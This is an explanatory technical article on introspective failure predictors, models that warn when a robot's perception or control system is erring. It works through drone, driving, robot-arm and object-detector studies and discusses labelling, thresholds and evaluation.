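# Introspective failure prediction models for perception and control systems

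## What is an introspective failure predictor?

An introspective failure predictor is a model that estimates whether another system is making a mistake or is about to make one. That system may be a perception system, which turns camera images or laser readings into a description of the surroundings, or a controller, which chooses the actions of a car or robot. Engineers build the predictor from a record of the system's past errors and run the two side by side, so that a warning comes early enough for the car or robot to stop or for a person to take over.

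An early example comes from *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016), in which a small drone flew between trees using a single forward-facing camera. A computer on the ground turned the images into a map of distances. In glare the camera over-exposes the images, the distances are wrong, and a drone that acts on them may hit a tree. So the researchers trained a second model on images for which they knew how accurate the distance map was. In later flights this model flagged runs of over-exposed images, and each time the drone switched from its planned path to a short emergency manoeuvre.

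### The parts, and one image on its way through them

The monitored system is the one whose errors we want to predict. In this example, it is the software that estimates distance using one camera. The software produces a map for a planner, which picks one of 78 candidate flight paths, each five metres long.

A failure label is the mark in the training data that records an error. Daftry and colleagues mounted a stereo camera beside the single-lens camera and treated the stereo map as the truth, because two lenses measure distance far more reliably than one. Each image's label was the share of candidate paths that the single-camera map correctly classified as clear or blocked. If the two maps agreed on 58 of the 78 paths, the label would be 0.74. Most later work uses yes-or-no labels. *SAFE* (2025), which describes a failure predictor for robot arms, labels each rollout (one complete attempt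 at a task) 1 if the robot failed and 0 if it succeeded.

The drone's failure predictor is a neural network with a simple classifier on top. It uses the camera image and the apparent motion between recent frames to produce a failure score between 0 and 1, which it learned to do from 50,000 labelled images. A higher score means the distance map is probably worse. The alarm threshold is the score that triggers a warning, here 0.5, and the response is what the drone does after the warning.

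Suppose the drone turns towards a low sun. The distance software and the predictor receive the same washed-out image at the same time. The distance software still produces a map, which may look normal. The predictor gives the image a score of, say, 0.8, because similar images in training led to bad maps. Since the score is above 0.5, the drone drops its plan and moves sideways for three seconds without turning. The researchers chose this manoeuvre because rotation and bad exposure were the known weaknesses of the distance software, and moving sideways gives the camera a chance of a better picture. Normal planning resumes once the scores fall. The drone doesn't use the stereo camera during this process, because that camera only supplied labels for training.

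*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) explains why a separate failure predictor can be useful when the alternative is to build its knowledge of errors into the original system. Some vision systems do not learn from data, so they cannot be retrained. Others have an enormous number of possible answers. When a system assigns every pixel of an image to a category, for example, knowing that its answer is wrong does little to identify the right one. The predictor may also use features of the whole image that do not fit naturally into a system built from small patches. The case for a separate predictor is weaker for yes-or-no answers, because knowing that "yes" is wrong reveals the right answer. Zhang and colleagues reply that even then, the predictor may only identify images on which the answer is unreliable, such as a grey-scale photograph submitted to a detector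 of the colour red.

### Confidence and novelty

Two other kinds of warning look much like failure prediction.

A confidence score is the monitored system's own estimate of its certainty. An image classifier that assigns 98% to "stop sign" produces one as part of its normal output. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the system's own score often did better than the trained predictor, and the sum of the two did better than either. The weakness of these scores is that the same computation produces both the wrong answer and the confidence in it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the example of a robot policy that moves steadily while putting an object down in the wrong place to explain why erratic motion is not enough of a warning sign.

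Some kinds of model are more confident in their mistakes than others. In *Knowing When We Don't Know*, Grimmett, Paul and colleagues (2013) trained five classifiers to tell stop signs from signs that ban lorries, and all five did so almost perfectly. They then showed the classifiers five other kinds of sign, such as "roadworks ahead", for which both available answers are wrong. They scored how evenly each classifier split its probability between the two answers, from 0 (everything on one answer) to 1 (half on each). LogitBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, had average scores between 0.007 and 0.021 across the five kinds of sign. A score of 0.02 corresponds to about 99.8% on one wrong answer. A Gaussian process classifier, which averages over all the models that fit the training data instead of keeping only the best, scored between 0.26 and 0.80. That is much better,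 though 0.26 still corresponds to roughly 96% on a wrong answer.

Unlike an introspective failure predictor, a novelty detector learns what normal or successful operation looks like and flags departures from it, whether or not the monitored system would fail on them. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require examples of failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes robot-policy failure detectors trained only on successful runs. However, a novelty detector can flag unfamiliar inputs that the system would handle correctly and miss familiar ones that cause it to fail.

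For an unfamiliar and harmless input there is another drone, this one in simulation. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, trained it to steer through randomly placed obstacles and then changed the layout to four obstacles at random positions. The drone did about as well as before: its average cost, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how close it came to an obstacle, differed by 0.02, in the right direction. Two standard novelty detectors nevertheless flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets. (Both worked from the output scores of the drone's own network, so the line between confidence and novelty is less clean in practice than on paper.)

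Failures on familiar inputs are more ordinary. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, collected 25 failed and 25 successful attempts by a two-armed robot to stack blocks in its usual set-up. They note that in familiar scenes, a grip slips, a hand hides the object from the camera, or small errors of movement add up. For perception, Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, point out that novelty detection cannot capture errors that come from noise or a partial view, such as errors in judging distance in the shadowed part of a scene. Those distance estimates may be wrong even when shadows are common in the training images.

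Farid and colleagues studied distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use, such as new objects, another city, or snow instead of leaves. They proposed that a detector should flag a shift from training conditions D to new conditions D′ only if C, the average cost of the policy π, is greater under D′ than under D. Their detector checks this by monitoring costs as they accumulate. When they gave bowls to a robot arm that had learned to grasp mugs, the detector needed four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm to flag the shift. The method detects whether the robot has left the conditions it can cope with, but unlike a failure predictor, it does not warn before a particular grasp goes wrong.

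### Detection, false alarms and where to put the threshold

The detection rate is the share of failures that trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of successes that trigger one. For example, suppose that in five rollouts, the two failures reach scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the three successes reach 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the predictor catches both failures, a detection rate of 100%, and interrupts one of the three successes, a false-alarm rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 eliminates the false alarm but also one of the two detections.

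Because both rates depend on the threshold, researchers also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. The five rollouts form six failure-success pairs, and the failure scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%, compared with an expected 50% for random scores.

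On this measure, trained failure predictors can do much better than a model's own confidence. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the simulated tests in *SAFE*, four scores based on OpenVLA's confidence had AUROCs between 44% and 54%, about as good as chance, while predictors trained on its successes and failures reached 70% to 73%. Confidence scores don't always perform this poorly. The best one reached 69% with another policy, π0-FAST.

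*EqC* reports a stronger recent result, an AUROC of 92% on simulated tabletop tasks, many of them with altered cameras, lighting or instructions. Its controller generates each movement by refining a random starting point step by step, and the failure score measures how far that refinement departs from the pattern learned from demonstrations. When the alarm sounded only after the score had stayed above the threshold for 11 planning steps in a row, it caught 77.9% of failures and interrupted 8.5% of successful runs.

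Someone still has to choose the threshold. A common choice is a conformal threshold, which is based on the scores of held-out successful runs and limits false alarms. In the simplest form, the designer takes 99 successful runs that were not used in training, records the highest failure score in each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. Setting the threshold at the 90th score limits false alarms to 10% of successful runs. This works because a new successful run, if it is of the same kind as the 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the top ten places are above the threshold. *SAFE* varies the threshold over the course of a run and provides the same kind of guarantee.

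The conformal guarantee covers only successful runs, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum detection rate. Even a predictor that outputs random numbers can have a valid conformal threshold. The guarantee also holds only while the new runs are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that shuffling old and new together would make no statistical difference, and distribution shift breaks that condition.

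### The word "introspection"

The term "introspection" entered robotics through work on underground robots. In his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments* (2007), Morris worked with robots that mapped mines and tunnels, where people cannot easily go in and help. He argued that a robot has to assess itself as well as its surroundings, and built a framework that tracked the robot's operating state. In 2013, Grimmett and colleagues applied the term to classifiers, using it to mean that a classifier is suitably uncertain when it is wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then predicted failure from the input image alone, without using the system's output. Daftry and colleagues applied that idea to a flying robot and named it introspective perception.

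The term "introspection" has since broadened. Rabiee and Biswas still use it in the strict sense, for a second learned model that predicts perception errors from raw sensor data, but they estimate the distribution of likely errors, whereas earlier work gave a yes or no. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses it for any mechanism by which a robot recognises at run time that its predictions are unreliable. *EqC* applies it to a score derived from the controller's own calculations, with no second model and no training on failures.

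Daftry and colleagues built what they call a "learned performance model", a statistical link between kinds of image and how well the distance software did on them. Their predictor involves no awareness, although they quote a dictionary sense of introspection, the contemplation of one's own thoughts, in a footnote. It does not look inside the distance software, and the same approach also worked on the two other distance estimators they tried.

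A learned performance model is trained on past performances, so the only failures it can learn from are those that somebody has already seen and labelled. But failures are most common in situations the record doesn't cover. Rabiee and Biswas observe that robots in new surroundings tend to fail in situations that their developers had not considered. *SAFE* reports that vision-language-action models have success rates as high as 80% to 90% on tasks from training, but 30% to 60% on new ones.

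It is not yet clear whether a predictor trained on past failures can warn of new kinds of failure, though there are hints that it can. The forest drone's model also flagged open ground, which it had not met in training, but nobody could check during the flight whether the distance map was actually bad there. A good score on familiar disturbances would not settle the question either. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that researchers cannot tell whether a monitor is detecting a coming failure or only recognising a disturbance it learned from, unless they test it on kinds of camera image change that they kept out of training.

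## How does a system find out which of its past outputs were errors?

If no person, sensor or later event marks an error, it enters the training data as an example of correct operation, and the failure predictor learns to give similar inputs a low failure score. The labels therefore limit which failures the predictor can warn of, even before anyone chooses a network or a threshold.

Every label comes from a comparison, and each kind of comparison misses some errors.

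### A better sensor, or a later look

Rabiee and Biswas describe the comparison for perception systems in general. Suppose the system estimates a quantity whose true value is x, such as the distance to a wall. Its output is

x̂ = x + δ, where the error δ follows a distribution φ(z).

Here z is the raw sensor data. In the full version, φ also depends on earlier estimates that the system takes as input. Many perception systems assume one fixed error distribution for all conditions. In this formulation, the distribution changes with the image, so errors may be small on a textured wall in even light and large on a wet floor full of reflections. To learn φ, the predictor needs samples of δ, which are hard to get because x is unknown.

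One solution is to use a more accurate measurement in place of the true value x. A few robots in a fleet carry a better sensor, such as a lidar, which measures distance with a laser. If its reading x̂′ is close to x, then x̂ − x̂′ is close to the error δ, and the robot can collect these samples as it drives, without human help. Daftry and colleagues used a stereo camera mounted on their drone as this kind of reference. The reference can also be a slower, more accurate algorithm that processes the recorded images afterwards.

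The other solution uses observations collected over time. A robot that drives past a doorway sees it from several positions, and its estimate of the doorway's location usually improves with each view. Software can use the refined estimate to compute where a corner of the doorway should appear in a given image. The difference between that position and where the perception system found the corner is a sample of δ.

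An earlier project, *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019), used the first method on a wheeled robot with two ordinary cameras and a Kinect, a depth camera that uses infrared light. For each point on a grid in front of the robot, the stereo software and the Kinect separately classed the floor within 10 cm as free or blocked. The label was a true positive if both found an obstacle, a true negative if neither did, a false positive if only the stereo software did, and a false negative if only the Kinect did. The researchers stored each label with the patch of image around the point, collecting about 6 million patches over about 1.4 km of driving. When they set aside the 30% of patches on which the trained predictor was least certain, it assigned the rest to the four classes with more than 96% accuracy, a 6% improvement on its accuracy for all patches.

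The 2023 work applied the method to a neural network that estimates depth from stereo images. The tests used a simulator, which supplies exact distances, and counted a pixel as a failure if its depth was wrong by more than a metre. The predictor had a recall (the share of actual cases found) of 0.87 and a precision (the share of flagged cases that were real) of 0.63. A method that flagged almost nothing still had a recall of 0.50, so the researchers seem to have averaged over failed and correct pixels, which would make 0.50 the floor. In a simulated neighbourhood that was not in either network's training data, recall fell to 0.82.

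An obvious alternative to the learned predictor is to train three copies of the depth network and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. This did about as well, with a recall of 0.85 on familiar streets and 0.83 in the new neighbourhood, and its precision was slightly higher in both. The learned predictor gave better probabilities and was much faster, taking 17 milliseconds per image instead of 245.

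Rabiee and Biswas applied labels from time to visual mapping, in which software matches points between successive camera images to build a map and locate the camera in it. Their predictor estimated how far off the matched points would be in each part of the image, and the mapping software gave less weight to points with larger predicted errors. On a university campus with glare, shadows and pedestrians, the average distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 metres, and the error in measured movement fell from 9.20% to 5.85%. On KITTI, a standard set of road recordings with few such difficulties, the movement error was 0.77% with or without the predictor. In two simulated drives with fast turns, the predictor made performance worse because the software discounted unreliable points and then had too few left to track.

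This way of collecting labels doesn't require waiting for catastrophic failures. Points on the robot's own moving shadow are bad landmarks, and they produce large errors even when the rest of the scene is reliable enough to keep the map usable. The predictor can learn about shadows from those harmless cases. When the shadow later covers most of the image and would ruin the map, the software already gives it less weight. This works only for catastrophic failures that build up from small, frequent errors.

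The labels also become outdated when engineers retrain the perception system, because they describe the errors of the earlier version. Engineers then have to update the predictor as well. Rabiee and Biswas expect a modest adjustment to the predictor to be enough after a small update to the perception system.

### Errors that both sources share

The reference has an error of its own, δ′, so the comparison actually measures

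x̂ − x̂′ = (x + δ) − (x + δ′) = δ − δ′.

If a glass wall is 5 metres away and both the stereo software and the reference give 8, the difference is zero and the output is labelled "correct". If the stereo software gives 5 and only the reference gives 8, a correct output is recorded as a 3-metre error. Comparing outputs with a reference works when the reference is much more accurate than the monitored system, or at least fails on different occasions.

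Using different sensors does not guarantee independent errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examined networks that saw the same digits from different directions, and concluded that independence cannot be taken for granted even when the data sources differ. Cameras and lidars differ more than two views of a digit, so the result is only suggestive for cars. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults that break the independence assumption. Frozen or delayed data can corrupt the measurements before the software combines them. A calibration fault, such as a wrong record of where a sensor sits on the car, shifts positions everywhere while each sensor looks healthy. If these measurements were used to label past outputs, such a shift would cause correct outputs to be recorded as errors across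 the whole scene.

Errors also go unrecorded when the reference sensor stops working. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so Rabiee and Biswas could collect labels only indoors, or outdoors without much sun. Their record therefore contains no stereo errors from strong sunlight, although glare is a well-known cause of them and blinded the forest drone. The same paper describes an earlier method that finds an object detector's errors by looking for objects detected in only one image of a stereo pair. This method doesn't catch objects that the detector misses in both images.

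### The human driver as reference

No sensor measures the action a controller should have taken, so Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used a person's driving as the standard. They split about 150,000 sequences recorded on Swiss roads, with video, speed and steering angle, into three equal parts. They used the first to train a network to predict speed and steering from the video and the car's recent motion, the second to train the failure predictor, and the third to test both. The failure predictor needed separate training data because a driving network does unusually well on the data it was trained on, which would have left too few errors to learn from.

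The label is 1 if, at any moment in the next two seconds, the network's speed or steering differs from the human's by more than a threshold. The paper tests three pairs of thresholds, from 2 km/h and 5 degrees up to 5 km/h and 10 degrees. It then compares a hypothetical car that hands control to a person for the riskiest quarter of the driving time with one that hands over equally often at regular intervals. The gain in safety was 19% under the strictest definition of failure and 154% under the loosest. The paper does not define this gain, but the numbers are consistent with the amount of driving per remaining failure. If so, handovers based on the predictor left about 30% of the original failures under the loosest definition, while regular handovers left 75%.

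The labels mark where the network's output differs from what one driver did, which is not always an error. The network did not know where the driver was going, so a left turn at a junction counted as a failure if the network had predicted going straight on. Hecker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and junctions were among the places with the most labelled failures. They also suspect that the strictest thresholds mostly picked up noise in how people steer and hold their speed.

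Comparing the network with the driver misses other errors. If both overlook a cyclist, they agree and the label is "safe". The human was also in control throughout the recordings, so each prediction started from a position that a competent driver had chosen. A network that always steers slightly to the left would therefore stay under the threshold, even though it would leave the road if it were driving the car.

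### The outcome of a whole run

A robot arm can attempt a task, and the system can record whether it succeeded. This label takes the least effort to collect, at one bit per rollout, and *SAFE* trains on it. However, it does not show when a failure happened. Suppose a run lasts 200 steps and the robot loses its grip at step 151. If training treats every step of a failed run as a failure, the first 150 steps, three quarters of the total, carry the wrong label.

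Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, measured what this costs. They went through 500 simulated runs for each of three robot policies, frame by frame, and marked when the robot first clearly departed from the task. If it recovered and succeeded, they marked the recovery too. Whole-run labels record such a run as a clean success. (A predictor meant to warn early needs labels that start before the mistake is visible, which is a further choice.)

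Their detector first learns from crude signs of trouble in the planned movements, such as successive plans that disagree or movements close to zero. People then annotate only the runs on which it is least certain, equal to 15% of the runs from the three training tasks. On familiar tasks, it separated bad moments from good ones with an AUROC of 95% for the policy π0 and 75% for OpenVLA. The better of two detectors trained on whole-run labels reached 83% and 64%. Detectors trained only on a similar number of annotated runs reached 80% and 51%. Their precise labels were not enough by themselves to match the whole-run labels, which were less precise but more plentiful.

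Marking the moment of failure by hand is also partly subjective. Some failures, such as getting stuck or trying the same grasp again and again, have no exact time, unlike dropping a cup. To test how early its alarms came, *SAFE* marked failure a few seconds after the robot got stuck, or after a few repeated attempts. If a run looked plausible until time ran out, the failure was placed at the end. Successful runs were left unmarked, although some may have contained subtle signs of trouble.

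Nobody interrupted these robots. On a public road someone has to.

### When a person takes over

Test cars and cars with driver assistance produce a steady supply of takeovers, which can be used as failure labels, as disengagements recorded on BMW cars have been. But the person takes over before the outcome is known. *MILE* (2025), which models how people intervene when they supervise a robot, treats the decision to intervene as based on the person's prediction that the robot may fail. On this account, a takeover label records a human prediction of failure.

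In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied an unusual case in which the monitored "system" was a person. Twenty-five trainees drove cars in Las Vegas from a remote control station, while a safety driver sat in each car and could take over. Over 14,292 km, the researchers counted 183 takeovers that they attributed to the trainee's driving. In 38% of these, the trainee did not respond in time to other traffic or an obstacle. Another 22% involved lane departures, and 19% involved late braking for a stop sign or traffic light.

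Trainees had to announce what they were about to do. In 25 of the 27 late-braking cases among trainees with less than 200 km of experience, the trainee had seen the sign or light and called it out, but the safety driver took over because the braking looked inadequate. Hans and Adamy say they cannot tell whether the interventions were necessary, or whether danger would have followed without them.

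The same doubt applies to trends in takeovers. Takeovers per 100 km fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 km, which Hans and Adamy attribute to learning. They are probably right, but takeovers would fall in a similar way if the safety driver had come to trust the trainee.

Ordinary drivers take over for even more varied reasons. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers who were supervising cars that steered and controlled their own speed. About 60% were turns, lane changes, stops at lights or signs, or scenes too unclear to use. A predictor trained with every takeover labelled as a failure would largely have learned to recognise junctions. The sorting was also uncertain, since reviewers who relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first label agreed with it 79% of the time.

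Wang and Zhou then studied the moments before a takeover when a car is catching up with the vehicle in front. They measured urgency by looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. A car that closes at 4 metres per second on a gap of 20 metres has a looming of 0.20 per second. They also fitted a model to how drivers braked just after taking over, and used it to simulate how such a driver would have handled the second before the takeover. If the simulated driver's looming is 0.19 per second, the car's looming exceeds it by 0.01.

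The main analysis covered 1,887 of these closing episodes, 308 of which ended in disengagement. The researchers chose the episodes for comparison, so this proportion is not a natural rate of takeovers. For each extra 0.01 of excess looming, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher, after allowing for closing speed, looming itself and other factors. Drivers were therefore more likely to take over when the car approached faster than people tend to when driving. They seem to judge risk by how a human would brake, and they can take over for this reason even when the assistance is working exactly as designed.

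Excess looming is only part of the explanation. Adding it to a model that already contained the other factors raised the AUROC slightly, from 75.6% to 76.5%, and Wang and Zhou do not claim to have found what makes a driver act. In 12 of the 308 cases, the log contains no pedal or steering input around the disengagement.

### The failure that nobody got to see

A takeover also hides what the system would have done, since once the driver has braked, nobody can observe whether the car would have braked by itself. Statisticians call this censoring, or selective labels when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up in court. Similarly, a bank never learns whether an applicant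 it turned down would have repaid the loan.

In those examples, readers can at least see that the outcome is missing. A driving log is more misleading if engineers record a missing outcome as a "failure".

One remedy is to simulate the missing outcome. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company estimated which takeovers would have ended in contact with another road user. It first simulated what its own car would have done and then, if the car's path overlapped with another road user's, how that road user would have reacted. The second step is the weaker one. In one case, the simulated car slowed for a pedestrian and was hit by the vehicle behind, which had no reason to slow in reality but whose driver would probably have braked if the car ahead had slowed.

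Expert opinion is another substitute. In medicine, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients whose recovery nobody could observe because of decisions about their treatment. The researchers test their models in the usual way on patients whose outcomes are certain, and against experts' guesses of what would have happened for the rest. Engineers could do the same with videos of takeovers. But Wang and Zhou's reviewers disagreed on a fifth of the clips when they only had to name the situation, and guessing what would have happened without the takeover is harder.

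One can observe both outcomes only in a fully simulated world. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of a simulated robot and its policy every few steps. They then restored each state and let the policy continue several times with slight random disturbances. Among 66 failed runs of one policy, 14 contained a saved state from which the policy had at least an even chance of success if it continued, by a deliberately cautious estimate. A supervisor who stepped in at that point would have logged a failure even though the policy was at least as likely to succeed as to fail.

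An invented example shows how far takeover labels can differ from the actual errors. A car approaches slower traffic 1,000 times, and in 20 of these approaches its software detects the vehicle ahead too late. Those 20 are the errors we want to label. Two drivers each supervise the same 1,000 approaches, and the engineers label every takeover a failure and every other approach normal.

| | Cautious driver | Relaxed driver |
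|---|---|---|
| Takeovers, recorded as failures | 60 | 8 |
| Takeovers in which the software was in error | 16 | 6 |
| Takeovers in which it would have braked in time | 44 | 2 |
| Errors recorded as normal driving | 4 | 14 |
| Apparent failure rate | 6.0% | 0.8% |

The true error rate is 2.0%. The cautious driver's log shows three times that rate, and 44 of its 60 failure labels are wrong. The relaxed driver's log shows less than half the true rate, because in 14 cases the vehicle ahead pulled away and nobody noticed the error. A third driver might take over during 8 of the errors and 12 sound approaches. That log would show the correct rate of 2.0%, but 12 of its 20 failure labels would be wrong and 12 errors would be missing, so a plausible rate is not evidence that the labels are correct.

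The harm from wrong labels depends on where they occur. If the cautious driver's 44 needless takeovers are scattered at random, they add noise, and more data helps. But if most of them happen behind lorries, the predictor learns to associate lorries with failure, and more data from the same driver reinforces that mistake.

The test data usually come from the same kind of log, which makes the problem hard to detect. A perfect predictor that raises an alarm on the 20 real errors and nothing else would appear to catch 16 of 60 failures when tested against the cautious driver's log. It would appear to catch 6 of 8 and raise 14 false alarms when tested against the relaxed driver's log.

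## How are the errors of a perception system predicted?

A failure predictor can use the perception system's sensor data or its intermediate calculations. The forest drone's predictor used only the camera images. More recent predictors for cars use the intermediate calculations, and obtaining these adds little computation because the perception system has to perform them anyway.

### From the image alone

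Daftry and colleagues built their predictor from two convolutional networks, which detect small patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones. One network takes a single frame, and the other takes optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each part of the picture has moved over the last few frames. Using both inputs helps because the distance software has trouble with over-exposure, which is visible in a single frame, and with sudden turns, which are visible only across several frames. A support vector machine then combines the outputs of both networks, adding them up with learned weights to produce a failure score from 0 to 1.

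The researchers collected 60,000 forest images in summer and winter, with labels from the stereo camera, and used 50,000 of them for training. That is little data for networks of this size, so they first trained the still-image network on a large collection of ordinary photographs and the motion network on about 20,000 video clips of human actions. They set aside the other 10,000 images in whole stretches of video, because a random split would have put almost identical neighbouring frames in both the training and test sets and made the test too easy.

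To test the predictor, they sorted the images by failure score, let the system refuse the least reliable ones, and measured the average error of the distance maps for the rest. Suppose the maps for eight images are wrong by 1 metre and the maps for two others by 6 metres, so the average error is 2 metres. A perfect predictor that may refuse a fifth of the images would reduce this to 1 metre, while refusing images at random would leave it at 2 metres on average. They repeated the test for every possible share of refused images and plotted the error as a curve, which showed that the drone's predictor did much better than random refusal.

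The predictor also did better than the distance software's own uncertainty estimate, the average variance of the distances in each image. This is surprising, because the variance comes from inside the software, while the predictor uses only the image. Daftry and colleagues suggest that a measure tied to particular kinds of error cannot cover the whole range of failures. With less accurate distance software, the variance was almost useless, but the predictor still worked well.

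The drone then flew through the forest at 1.5 metres per second, on a light tether that US regulations required. It averaged more than 1,000 metres before the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash, significantly farther than without the predictor. The difference was larger where the trees were denser.

The flights tested the predictor and the emergency manoeuvres together. The researchers had designed the manoeuvres by hand for a few failure modes they already knew, so the added distance mostly shows that the drone could recognise and escape those failures. The evidence on unfamiliar failures is a single anecdote, the alarm over open ground.

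### Inside the detector

An object detector draws boxes around the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in an image. Its main part, the backbone, is a series of layers that turn the image into stacks of feature maps. Early maps respond to fine detail such as edges, and later maps respond to larger things such as a whole person. The numbers in these maps are called activations.

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, reduced each feature map in the last layer to its mean, maximum and standard deviation. They trained a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether the detector was performing poorly on the current frame. On new images from the training dataset, the classifier's AUROC was 80% to 90%, compared with 32% to 67% when the detector's average confidence was used as the failure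 score.

"Doing badly" meant a low mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects, reports ones that aren't there or puts boxes in the wrong place. The score is averaged over kinds of object, so it can hide a serious miss. *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) labelled a frame as an error if its mAP was below 0.5, and it shows a street scene that passed although the detector had missed a cyclist. Raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered the same method's AUROC on the KITTI road images from 95% to 64%.

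*Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by the same group, therefore uses a stricter label for lidar-based detectors, where a frame is an error if the detector missed at least one object. On NuScenes, a large set of city driving scenes, a predictor that used a middle layer of the detector had an AUROC of 93%, against 89% for the last layer. Earlier layers have a higher resolution, which may help because lidar readings are sparse.

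*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) applied the stricter label to camera images and let the predictor learn which layers to rely on. Its method, Layer Feature Attention, processes a frame as follows.

The detector processes the image as usual. Its backbone has four stages, which produce 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 feature maps. LFA averages each map down to a single number, so stage ℓ yields a list of numbers f_ℓ. The four lists differ in length, and a learned matrix W_ℓ and offset b_ℓ bring each of them to a common length:

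z_ℓ = LN(W_ℓ f_ℓ + b_ℓ)

LN rescales the result so that no stage dominates merely because its numbers are large. An attention step then combines the four lists into one summary, using the weights

α = softmax(qKᵀ / √d)

K holds a short description of each stage, q describes which information belongs in the summary, and d is the length of each description. Softmax turns the match between q and each description into a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weights depend on the image, so the predictor can rely more on fine detail in some frames and more on the overall scene in others. A small network then classifies the summary as "error" or "no error". Because the averaging discards all positions, this prediction applies to the whole frame and cannot locate the missed object.

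To label each frame, Keser and Knoll compared the detector's boxes with boxes drawn by people. A real object counts as found if a detected box of the same class overlaps its drawn box, and the area the two boxes share is at least half the area they cover together. The frame is labeled 1, meaning an error, if any real object is not found, even if the detector found 19 cars and missed only one.

LFA was tested with two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, on KITTI, which was recorded around one German city, and on BDD100K, a larger and more varied American dataset. The table compares LFA with a predictor that uses only the last layer.

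| Dataset and detector | AUROC, LFA | AUROC, last layer | Errors missed, LFA | Errors missed, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 91.2% | 89.1% | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 84.2% | 79.3% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 80.5% | 77.4% | 13.2% | 33.3% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 71.6% | 69.7% | 3.1% | 4.2% |

LFA has the higher AUROC in every row, but with DETR on KITTI it missed more than three times as many errors. The two measures can disagree because AUROC covers all possible thresholds, while a car uses only one. Keser and Knoll attribute the result to DETR's accuracy on KITTI, which leaves few error frames and imbalanced labels. Lowering LFA's threshold would catch more errors, but the paper does not report how many more false alarms this would cause, which an engineer needs to know.

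The predictor in the last row catches 97% of errors, but with an AUROC of 71.6% it must also flag at least 26% of the error-free frames, and in practice probably far more.

Most of the improvement over the last-layer method seems to come from using several layers. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, giving every layer equal weight raised the AUROC from 79.3% to 82.0%, and learned attention added another two points. Attention had a larger effect on the share of errors missed, which fell from 27.8% with equal weights to 19.9% with learned ones.

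The learned weights also differed between datasets. The second stage received half of the weight on KITTI, and the third received two thirds on BDD100K. Keser and Knoll suggest that the later layers are more robust to BDD100K's changing weather and light. The difference is a reason to doubt that a predictor trained on one dataset will work well on another.

Some of LFA's false alarms occurred on frames with incomplete labels, such as one where some distant vehicles were unlabeled. Keser and Knoll take this as a sign that LFA can reveal missing labels. But the detector had found those vehicles, so they were not misses that LFA should have warned of.

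### Following the activations over time

A detector often loses an object gradually, for example as a cyclist disappears behind a van. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether the recent history of the detector's activations helps predict missed objects in lidar data. For each feature map in the chosen layers, TRIM records the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network takes as input these statistics for the current frame and the three before it, a span of 1.5 seconds.

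The label covers only the area up to 50 metres in front of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. A frame is labelled an error if a road user in this area has no detection of the right kind within 3 metres. Of the 6,019 test frames from NuScenes, 918 were errors.

Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC slightly, from 68.6% to 70.4%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of errors, the false-alarm rate fell from 81.8% to 75.9%. On the test frames, that means about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, so about 18% of alarms would be correct, compared with 15% for frames picked at random. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as an extra signal that takes little computation, to be combined with other evidence, and not as a standalone alarm.

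The detector's confidence did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 44%. TRIM's inventors think this is because frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, and in a crowded frame the detector is usually very confident in at least one detection. A missed object may also have no box, and so no low confidence score to signal the error.

They also trained TRIM to predict errors in later frames. The AUROC was 69.7% for half a second ahead, 68.7% for 1.5 seconds and 66.8% for 2.5 seconds, compared with 69.2% for the current frame with the same layers. An object that the detector misses now is often still missed a second later, and the test does not separate new errors from continuing ones. The figures therefore do not show how far ahead TRIM can predict a new error.

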